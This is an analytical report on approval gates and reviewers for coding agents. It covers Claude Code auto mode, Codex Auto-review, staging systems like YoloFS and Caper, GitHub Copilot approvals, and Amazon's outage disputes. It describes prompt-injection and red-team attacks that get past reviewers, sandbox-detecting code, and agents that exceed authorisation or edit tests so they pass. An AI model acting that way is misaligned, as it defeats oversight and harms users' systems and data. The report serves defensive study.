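According to the current documentation, however, a user who wants to override a refusal has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. Writing "you can force-push" isn't enough. The approval normally covers one action. For some refusals, such as those for sending secrets to an outside service, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic hasn't published a miss rate that shows how much this rule helps.

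Vague requests can cause far more misses than the March figures suggest. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test of auto mode, used 128 requests that stated a clear goal but left the permitted targets or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

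Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the reviewer did not check. Agents that couldn't find the usual command-line tool for a cleanup task often edited the underlying files instead, and 93% of the unauthorised actions in those tasks got through. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

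The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so the 81% figure doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. Reasonable people might also disagree about what some of the requests authorised. But developers often write requests of this kind, such as "clean up old branches". A reviewer can judge much more easily whether a deletion is authorised when the developer names the branches to delete.

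Some models judge permission well when the evidence is explicit. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short scenarios that kept the proposed action the same but changed the permission, for example because someone had withdrawn it. Two of the eight reviewers they tested judged all 160 cases correctly, while another allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. The study didn't test auto mode or Auto-review. Its best results suggest that finding a permission in a long, informal conversation is harder than applying a clear one.

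Adding another reviewer can prevent wrong approvals but also block many legitimate requests. On 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules, the best model in the study made one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Requiring a second model to agree removed the wrong approval but blocked 171 legitimate requests that the first model had allowed.

### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. It uses a separate agent to answer Codex's requests in place of the user, but only requests to go beyond the sandbox, for instance to connect to a server. At release, the agent ran on GPT-5.4.

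Trębacz and colleagues argue that a separate reviewer is valuable because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the sandbox as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the 7 refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

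OpenAI also tested whether the reviewer refuses what it should, using mostly synthetic cases:

- It refused 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.
- It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, counting attempts to run an attacker's code, leak secrets or upload data.
- It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, this would mean a false-block rate of 0.9%.

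The 99.3% rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI also counted destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the reviewer mostly allowed these additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed.

We can't conclude from the 90.3% that Auto-review handles overeager actions better than auto mode, which stopped 83%, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Anthropic's sample is also so small that its reviewer's true rate could be about 90%.

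### How the two designs differ

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions | The same kinds of evidence, plus the agent's visible messages and tool outputs |
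| After repeated refusals | Approval prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| How a user can override a refusal | By naming the exact action and its danger | By approving one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

Suppose an agent proposes a shell command that would erase uncommitted work inside the project. Auto mode sends the command to the reviewer, but Codex runs it without review because deleting project files doesn't require leaving the sandbox.

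Suppose the agent runs a test suite in which a malicious package tries to send a password to an outside server. Codex's sandbox blocks the connection even if no one has spotted the package. In auto mode without a sandbox, the reviewer will probably allow the command because it looks like an ordinary test run.

Claude Code users can cover both cases by also turning on its sandbox. The agent then lists the servers a command needs, the reviewer evaluates them together with the command, and the harness opens access to those servers for that command only. For work with unfamiliar packages, this combination is much safer than auto mode alone.

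What the reviewer can see involves a similar trade-off. Codex's reviewer can see tool outputs, so it can often tell where the agent found a name or address. According to OpenAI's documentation, it can also look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does. But tool outputs can carry planted text to the reviewer as well as the agent. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Neither company has published a test that changes only this part of the design in the other's product, so it isn't clear whether letting the reviewer see tool outputs is better overall.

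### Later tests

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement reported two sets of tests by outside companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in Britain, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project and its surroundings. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

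The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets of attacks. The improvement carried over to the unseen attacks, where the new reviewer caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic didn't report whether the new reviewer also blocked more harmless actions, and blocking more actions overall is an easy way to lower the miss rate.

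Anthropic commissioned the other company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code with Codex. The testers wrote 72 scenarios with instructions planted in material the agent would read, and ran each one ten times.

| Product and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
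| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, Full Access | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. Auto-review had far more attacks to stop and cut their success rate by about two-thirds. The test therefore suggests that the Claude agents were harder to hijack in these scenarios, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's.

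The comparison also covers only the versions available in mid-July. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change them. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools.

None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they may provide little more information than 72 separate trials, because repeated runs of one scenario often end the same way. With no successes in 72 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the result.

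A contrary result came within three weeks. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August a researcher named Rehberger published an attack that got past auto mode with Opus 5, one of the models in the Trajectory Labs test. The attack worked in three or four of five runs in each of three set-ups. Rehberger cautions that such small samples don't give a general success rate. The results still show that a fixed set of scenarios can miss a weakness that a determined attacker finds.

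Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers harm of every kind, not just attacks. Serious harm meant at least level 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where level 7 is equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates are hard to compare because users chose their own mode and because the denominator is flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 10 contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all 10. If they flagged 159 manual sessions in total and 417 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. There is no evidence that flagging differed this much, but Anthropic didn't publish the figures that would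 rule it out.

Auto mode is very likely safer than clicking through prompts by reflex or skipping them. There is much weaker evidence that it is safer than careful review, or that it would stop an attack designed to defeat it.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for one business plan. At that stage, Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. All Claude Code users could choose it from 10 July, and from 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans.

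Other customers followed in September. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default by 28 September. Anthropic's documentation confirms that auto mode has been the default on every plan since version 2.1.283, both in the terminal and in VS Code. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

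The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), whose account was checked against the software in November, lists the sessions that still start in Manual mode: scripted runs, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and sessions in organisations that use the company's settings for American health-privacy law. Users who had already chosen another default keep it.

Codex seems to have left the choice with its users for longer. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an option added on 7 August that turns on Auto-review for a session, which would have little use if Auto-review were already the default. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced safer Auto-review defaults on 5 August for models with strong hacking abilities. In October, OpenAI revised a review check after an agent read a routine instruction too broadly,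 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk*. Automated approval is also spreading to finished code. GitHub now lets administrators turn it on, according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

Auto mode has changed since the March tests, so the error rates from those tests describe an older system. The reviewer now normally runs on a newer model, Sonnet 5. In March, its rules blocked an agent from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. They now allow this by default, unless another rule applies, for example because the changes contain secrets. A team that relied on the earlier block may no longer have it.

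Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't review actions.

Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes production changes, but with auto mode as the default, that review happens reliably only if someone sets it up. An ask rule for `git push` or a deployment command still prompts for approval in auto mode, even when the reviewer model would have allowed the action. Because the agent could write the same command in a form the rule doesn't match, the production system should also require a credential that the agent doesn't have.

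## Holding the effects of code until they are reviewed

A reviewer who sees only the command `make clean` cannot tell whether it will delete old build files or the source code. A gate can run the command in a separate copy of the project and check what changed. The real files stay as they were until a person or a program accepts the changes. If neither does, the harness discards the copy.

Reviewers can judge a command much better by its effects than by its text. But the command has to run first, so this kind of gate is safe only if all the harm stays inside the copy. That is true of a deleted file but not of an email sent to a customer.

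### Staging a whole session in YoloFS

YoloFS, the experimental filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary files. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and shows it to the agent in place of the old one, so the agent can edit, compile and test as usual. Programs outside YoloFS, including the developer's editor, still read the old files.

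After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed, deleted or renamed. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can later see what went wrong.

Staging cannot undo a program's reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to files. Users can allow or deny access to a file or folder, make it read-only, or require their approval before any access or before each change. When a program tries to open a file that requires approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the file's path. The rule applies to any command that touches the file, so the user doesn't have to predict how the agent will write its commands.

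With YoloFS, the build that contains a malicious dependency starts without an approval prompt. When the hidden script tries to read the developer's private login key, YoloFS blocks it and asks the user, who refuses. The agent then sees the blocked read and the altered command-line settings, goes back to the previous snapshot and chooses a different dependency. The agent cannot commit its own changes, so once it has finished, the user reviews the remaining ones and can commit them to the real files, discard them or leave them for later.

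### What agents noticed in their own changes

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One command formatted the source code but also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user before going ahead in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight, without being told to look for it.

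The other three commands did damage that looked like part of the task. One, a deployment script, copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The agent detected the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. The other two overwrote configuration files with plausible settings.

YoloFS still held these changes, so a user could have rejected them. But a script played the user in these tests, and nobody did the final review. The three cases show that the damage was still reversible, but not that a person would have caught it. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion would have been easier to spot than in a large project.

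The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying a file or searching a folder.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half, but only to the level Codex reached with its sandbox. The count excludes the final review, which adds at least one interaction to every session. The version of Claude Code in the test prompted users about most shell commands, so the gain over today's auto mode is probably smaller.

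YoloFS adds little delay. Read and write times for a large file were within 2% of those on Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. In a longer test that built and patched the Linux kernel, the only noticeable slowdown was an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Judging each command by its effects in Caper

YoloFS relies on the agent to notice its own mistakes during the session. Caper, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, gives that job to an automated reviewer and has it decide after every shell command. One of their recorded cases involves a script that is supposed to check a project's dependencies:

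1. The agent proposes `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. Caper runs the command in that container with the network switched off. A tracing tool records the files that the script opens, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts. Caper holds back the script's output, so the agent cannot read it yet.
3. Caper condenses the trace from 165 KB to a report of 3.4 KB. The report shows that the script read the password file `.env`, printed some text, tried to reach three network addresses and changed no files.
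4. A separate model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It blocks the command because checking dependencies doesn't require reading passwords or contacting outside servers.
5. Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. If the model had allowed the command, Caper would have kept the container as the command left it and passed on the output.

Caper runs an allowed command only once, so the reviewer judges the same run whose effects Caper keeps. If the command ran first as a trial and then again for real, it could behave differently the second time.

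The example also shows why a list of changed files is not enough. The list would have been empty because the script changed nothing. In the YoloFS tests, the agent needed no permission for files inside the project, so under those settings the script could have read `.env` and, with a working connection, sent it out.

### Caper's results on two benchmarks

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests that can easily lead to harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. They also tested it on YoloFS-Ext, 102 pairs of tasks that they built from the YoloFS projects. The two tasks in each pair have identical commands, but the tool in one secretly deletes or overwrites a file, while the tool in the other is harmless.

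| System | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | None |
| Four research systems that judge text | 15.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | None |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's lead on YoloFS-Ext is as large as it is because the benchmark's harm was deliberately hidden where a reviewer of text could not find it. SABER comes from another group and covers more kinds of harm, so its smaller gap is the better guide to ordinary use. Wu and colleagues corrected errors in SABER's automatic scoring, but Caper also led under the original scoring, with 9.0% against at least 16.0%.

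The comparison with auto mode used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer, rather than Claude models, so it doesn't test Anthropic's product as people use it. It does isolate the value of the evidence, because Caper used the same two models. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper, harmful outcomes on YoloFS-Ext fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

The 35.3% figure for YoloFS includes damage that a user could still have rejected, because the researchers scored the staged files before any user had reviewed them. The version they tested also never blocked access to files, so it lacked one of YoloFS's main protections. The results are still a fair test of whether agents correct themselves, which they often do. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those runs ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it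 undid nothing.

Another experiment compared observing effects with predicting them. A reviewer that read the whole conversation but had no report blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the same model first predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the false-block rate stayed at 61.8%. With the observed effects, the false-block rate fell to 1.0%, and harm was 7.8%. Prediction prevented slightly more harm, but developers are unlikely to keep a gate that blocks most harmless commands of this kind.

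The reviewer still has to interpret the report correctly. When the reviewer was a weaker model, the report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, presumably because the model had been preventing some harm just by blocking so much.

Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to reach a decision, about the same as the reviewer without a report. Snapshots and tracing added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten decisions per SABER task, the total delay is roughly 40 seconds. The model calls cost $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for a reviewer without the report and $0.006 for the agent alone. Most of the added cost comes from the reviewer rather than the report.

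Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. More tasks ended with the agent declining or stopping to ask. Some of those stops were surely right, but SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks for comparison, so it is unclear how many.

### Messages, payments and secrets

Discarding a copy cannot recall a message, reverse a payment or make a disclosed password secret again. If reviewers check the effects of code after it runs, the system therefore has to hold outgoing traffic as well as files until they finish.

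Caper cuts off the network, which breaks commands that need it, such as installing a package. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing package registries, because rollback removes whatever the command downloads into the container. Rollback protects the files, but a request to a permitted server can still carry a secret out. They also suggest a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder. This is safer, but a program that needs a real response will fail or behave differently.

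Holding a message is easier when the agent doesn't need a reply. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the bookings go through at once, because providers can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

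The researchers tested this with 500 emails from tasks that failed or that the system abandoned, so none of them should have gone out:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake (of 500) |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Undoing completed steps afterwards | 400 |
| Atomix with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods matched its result once developers had adapted them to email, so holding the message matters more than which system holds it. The last row shows how much the result depends on correct labels. A developer has to classify every tool, and an error can release effects that the gate should hold.

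Atomix controls when a message is sent, and developers can add a separate check on its content. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines control over timing with a check on content. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may reveal the key. Cordon keeps file changes in a separate copy and the message in an outbox, and records which earlier results each new result was based on. Before releasing anything, it checks whether material derived from a secret is about to reach someone who shouldn't have it.

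Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the researchers' test, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of harm Cordon targets, so the test shows that the design can work but does not measure how often such cases arise.

Holding a payment is harder, because later steps may depend on its outcome. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that most outside services are designed for deliberate requests from people, and offer little beyond a code that prevents duplicate requests and a compensating action such as a refund. It proposes that services accept an identifier for the agent's whole task and be able to reverse everything done under it. Until they do, a payment needs approval before it is made. Little research on agents addresses recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions,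 found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### Quarantine for tools that a model writes

Some agents write small programs and save them as tools for later tasks. An error in such a tool can do damage every time an agent uses it, so quarantining the code itself makes sense. The harness keeps a new tool off the list of available tools until it passes its tests.

For the support assistant at Adobe, Costa recommends a system that quarantines any tool that fails its tests and shows the failure to people on a dashboard. He lists this as advice for production rather than as part of his prototype, so the assistant's results don't measure how well quarantine works.

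Other projects have built something similar. *El Agente Forjador* (2026), a system for quantum simulation, drafts and tests each tool in a separate folder. Once all the tests pass, it copies the tool to a shared folder, where a reviewer agent checks it. *KubeIntellect* (2025), which manages computing clusters, runs each new tool in a sandbox, checks the output for correctness and security, and then adds the tool to its list, marked as written by a model.

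In *El Agente Forjador*, the same model writes the tool and its tests, then rewrites the tool until the tests pass, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of misused file access, some of which describe agents that changed a test to make it pass instead of fixing the code. The check would be more independent if a person wrote or approved the tests beforehand. Costa's rule that failures go to people would also help, at least for tools that can change something important.

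### When the code runs again

Even a thorough check covers only one run, and a script may do something different next month, on another machine or with other data. Wu and colleagues warn that an attacker could write code that detects the sandbox and does nothing harmful inside it, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither of their benchmarks includes such an attacker.

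Checking every run, as Caper does, is safer than approving a script once and trusting it from then on. But this protection ends when the code leaves the agent's container. A build script that passed every check there may later run unchecked on a colleague's laptop or a production server.

### A final review can also be too long

Staging replaces many small approval requests with one large review. In the YoloFS kernel test, the last step committed more than 100,000 files, too many for anyone to read. An illustration by Zhong and colleagues shows a review with three changes: a new login key for an attacker, a deleted security log, and a script that replaces the shell's startup file. A person would probably notice all three on such a short list but could easily miss them among thousands of build files.

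Harmful changes that look reasonable are even harder to catch. In the YoloFS tests, the agent accepted damage in three cases, all of which would also have looked plausible to a hurried person. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed only 39% of the hidden defects in finished code.

A review screen could help by hiding files that a build can recreate and putting deletions and changes outside the project at the top. Committing after each finished piece of work would keep the lists shorter. An automated reviewer could also reject clearly damaging changes during the session, leaving the person to review the rest. No published test shows how well people review staged changes, with or without these aids, so a team can't assume that the final review will catch what the agent missed.

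### What products offer

YoloFS, Caper, Cordon and Atomix are research prototypes. Products offer simpler forms of the same ideas, and some only restore files after a change instead of holding it back.

Anthropic's Claude Code has checkpoints, which save the state of the files before each user message so that the user can later rewind to that point. Checkpoints track only edits made with Claude Code's own editing tools. Rewinding cannot recover a file that a shell command deleted, and it usually doesn't undo edits made by subagents. Hidden effects are most likely in shell commands, so checkpoints are convenient for undoing edits but a poor defence against dangerous commands. Anthropic tells users to also keep using version control.

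Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes broader snapshots, which include project files, the conversation and connected databases.

Docker's "clone mode" quarantines an agent's edits. The agent works on a private copy of the repository inside a virtual machine, and its edits stay there until the user fetches them or the agent pushes a branch. The agent can still read the original repository, so clone mode doesn't protect a password stored there. In "direct mode", the agent's edits reach the developer's files at once. The two modes can look alike during a session, so users may want to check which one is on before giving the agent a risky command.

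AgentFS, from the database company Turso, also keeps an agent's writes in a separate layer. The user can compare that layer with the original folder, which AgentFS never modifies.

| System | What it does with changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Holds file changes until the user commits them | Research prototype |
| Caper | Keeps or reverses each shell command's changes | Research prototype |
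| Cordon, Atomix | Hold messages as well as some local changes | Research prototypes |
| Docker clone mode | Holds code changes until someone fetches them or the agent pushes them | Product |
| AgentFS | Keeps file changes in a separate layer | Available software |
| Claude Code checkpoints | Restore files edited with the built-in tools | Product |
| Replit checkpoints | Restore files and connected databases | Product |

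Developers can hold effects today by running the agent on a separate copy of the code, keeping real passwords out of its reach and opening the network only to the servers the task needs. The agent can then delete or rewrite anything in its copy with little harm, and its finished code can stay in a pull request until someone reviews it.

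## Signing off generated code before merge and deployment

When an agent works in a separate copy of a project, its code reaches customers only after somebody merges it into the main version and releases it. Long before coding agents existed, software teams set up checks at both points so that colleagues could review one another's work. They now use the same checks for code written by agents.

### From a branch to the live site

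Take an agent that has to correct how an online shop calculates delivery charges. On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, the correction goes through these steps:

1. The agent creates a branch and commits its changes there. The main version stays as it was.
2. It opens a pull request, which shows every changed line and proposes merging the branch.
3. GitHub starts the project's workflows, which are scripts that build the code and run its tests on a separate machine.
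4. Reviewers read the changes, then approve them or ask for more work. A project can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges.
5. Someone merges the branch into the main version.
6. Another workflow deploys the new version to the servers that run the shop. In some teams a person starts this step, while others deploy every merge automatically.

In a team that deploys every merge automatically, step 4 may be the last time anyone decides whether customers get the code.

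Step 3 often comes before any review, even though running the tests means running the agent's code. The workflow may hold secrets, such as a database password or a key for publishing packages. If planted text has misled the agent into adding a test that sends those secrets to an outside server, the secrets leak when that test runs, and rejecting the pull request afterwards doesn't undo the leak. The harmful code could also be in a build script or in a new package that runs code when installed. A mistake can also do damage, for instance if a test empties its database when it finishes and the workflow has connected it to a shared database.

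The safest arrangement is to run the tests in a workflow that has no secrets and can only read the repository. Jobs that need secrets can wait until someone has reviewed the code.

### Holding Copilot's workflows for a person

GitHub's agent, Copilot, can take on a task and open a pull request with the result. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes more changes, no workflow runs until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub requires this because workflows may have access to tokens, secrets or repository permissions, depending on the project's setup.

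That click allows the code to run but does not approve it for merging. Before clicking, a reviewer should look for changes to tests, build scripts, dependencies and workflow files, and can leave the quality of the code for later. Every push needs approval, so an agent that takes five attempts to fix a failing test needs five clicks. Approval fatigue is a risk here too. GitHub also acknowledges that waiting for approval delays finding out whether Copilot's work passes the tests.

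Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive this approval for a repository, though GitHub still requires it by default. A waiver is reasonable if the workflows hold nothing worth stealing and can't change anything outside the test machine, but it is a poor choice if the same workflow runs the tests and deploys the site. The waiver also covers future pull requests, so a colleague who adds a deployment key to a workflow six months later may not know that Copilot's code now runs there without anyone's approval.

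### When Copilot's review counts as an approval

Copilot can also review pull requests. Since September 2026, each of its reviews has included an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. The assessment is only advice by default, but an administrator can allow Copilot to submit approvals that count towards the number the repository requires. The feature is in public preview.

In a repository that requires one approval, Copilot's can therefore be the only one. GitHub's announcement includes no separate rule for pull requests that Copilot wrote, so a team that turns this on should check whether the same product could both write and approve a change. Requiring a second approval that comes from a person would prevent this.

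Two limits make Copilot's approvals safer. An approval lapses if someone pushes new commits afterward, as a person's would. Otherwise an agent could get a harmless draft approved and then replace it. Administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A cautious team might start with documentation and translations, and exclude workflow files, dependency lists and deployment settings, because a small change to any of these can alter what runs with access to the project's secrets.

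GitHub Issues, where projects track bugs and requests, offers approvals that look similar but provide much less protection. Agents can label, assign or close issues, and they can submit these changes as suggestions. The agent rates its own confidence in each change, and by default only changes with medium or low confidence wait for someone to accept or decline them. GitHub calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control". Its servers do not stop an agent with permission to change issues from applying a change directly instead of suggesting it.

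A required approval on a pull request is a stronger gate because GitHub blocks an unapproved merge whatever the agent does, unless the agent's account has permission to bypass or change the rule. A team can check whether GitHub enforces its gate by using the agent's account to try to merge a harmless, unapproved change in a spare repository.

### Production access at AWS

Public accounts of Amazon's sign-off gates conflict, partly because they concern different incidents and different rules. The first incident, in December 2025, affected Cost Explorer, a tool AWS customers use to track spending. The Financial Times linked the outage to an AI agent. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that there had been two such outages.

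Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It said the event affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and called the report of a second AWS event "entirely false". It also announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

The two explanations of the December event are compatible. An agent may have taken the harmful action, and an overly broad access role may have allowed it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script could have misused the same role, but that doesn't rule out the agent's involvement.

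The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the review covers access by an agent. The second question matters because if a colleague approves an engineer's access to production and the engineer's agent then runs a hundred commands using that access, the colleague has reviewed none of them.

### The retail outages of March 2026

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four severe incidents in one week. The company discussed them at a weekly operations meeting on 10 March. Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes.

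Amazon told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In a post on its site, Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It wrote that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

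A third account comes from internal documents. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's finding that an early version of a document for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, and that the reference was deleted beforehand. Business Insider, as summarised by NDTV, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get each change reviewed by two people, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's central reliability rules.

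| Reported rule | Source | What it covers | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Amazon | Production access at AWS | Confirmed |
| Senior sign-off | Financial Times | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | Denied |
| Two reviewers for 90 days | Business Insider, from internal documents | Changes to about 335 critical retail systems | Not mentioned in its March post |

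The 90-day rule may be consistent with Amazon's denial. As reported, the rule applied to changes to certain systems, whether or not the engineer had used AI, so Amazon could have introduced it and still truthfully denied a new requirement for engineers "working with AI tools". This is only an inference from the wording, and the Financial Times's more specific claim about senior sign-off remains in dispute.

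If the 90 days began in March, they ended in June. No public account appears to record whether Amazon then dropped the two-reviewer rule, extended it or replaced it with the permanent safeguards it promised in its internal document. In October, the company revised its description of what it expects from software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, presents the revision as a reminder that the outcome matters more than the tools an engineer uses.

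### What the two largest outages suggest

NDTV's summary gives the number of lost orders for two of the incidents. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to this outage, so it is probably the one that involved the outdated wiki. On 5 March, the company lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a production change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

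The larger outage therefore came from a change that bypassed an existing gate. Requiring a second reviewer would not have helped if the engineer could still deploy without review. The deployment system has to block changes that lack the required approvals, with a separate, closely logged route for emergencies.

The smaller outage is a reason to base a gate on the system at risk rather than on who or what wrote the code. If Amazon's account is right, AI supplied advice but no code, so a rule for AI-written code would not have covered the change. A rule for AI-assisted changes might have covered it, but only if the engineer had declared that the advice came from an AI tool. A rule for every change to a critical system doesn't depend on that declaration.

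Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

He recommends relying more on fixed prohibitions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. His criticism doesn't conflict with Amazon's peer review for production access if those reviews are infrequent. But requiring two reviewers for every change to 335 systems could easily become the sort of routine he describes.

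### What a second reviewer can catch

A reviewer of a pull request sees changes to files, and can catch a problem only if it leaves some trace there. The delivery-charge example could go wrong in several ways:

| Problem | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| The agent changed a test so that a wrong total passes | The old and new versions of the test |
| The agent also rewrote the tax calculation | Changes to files the task didn't require |
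| A new package contains malicious code | Often just the package's name and version |
| The agent relied on an outdated list of charges | Reasonable-looking code with wrong numbers |
| The code is too slow for the live database | Code that passes on a small test database |
| The agent deleted a shared branch while working | Nothing |
| Someone deployed a different version | Nothing |

Human review is most useful for the first two problems. An automated test can't detect that it has been replaced, but a colleague can ask why a bug fix needed a different expected answer. Whether review catches the next three depends on what the reviewer knows. A colleague who sets the delivery charges would spot the outdated list at once, while a better programmer from another team might not. Choosing a reviewer who knows the affected system may therefore help more than adding a second reviewer who doesn't.

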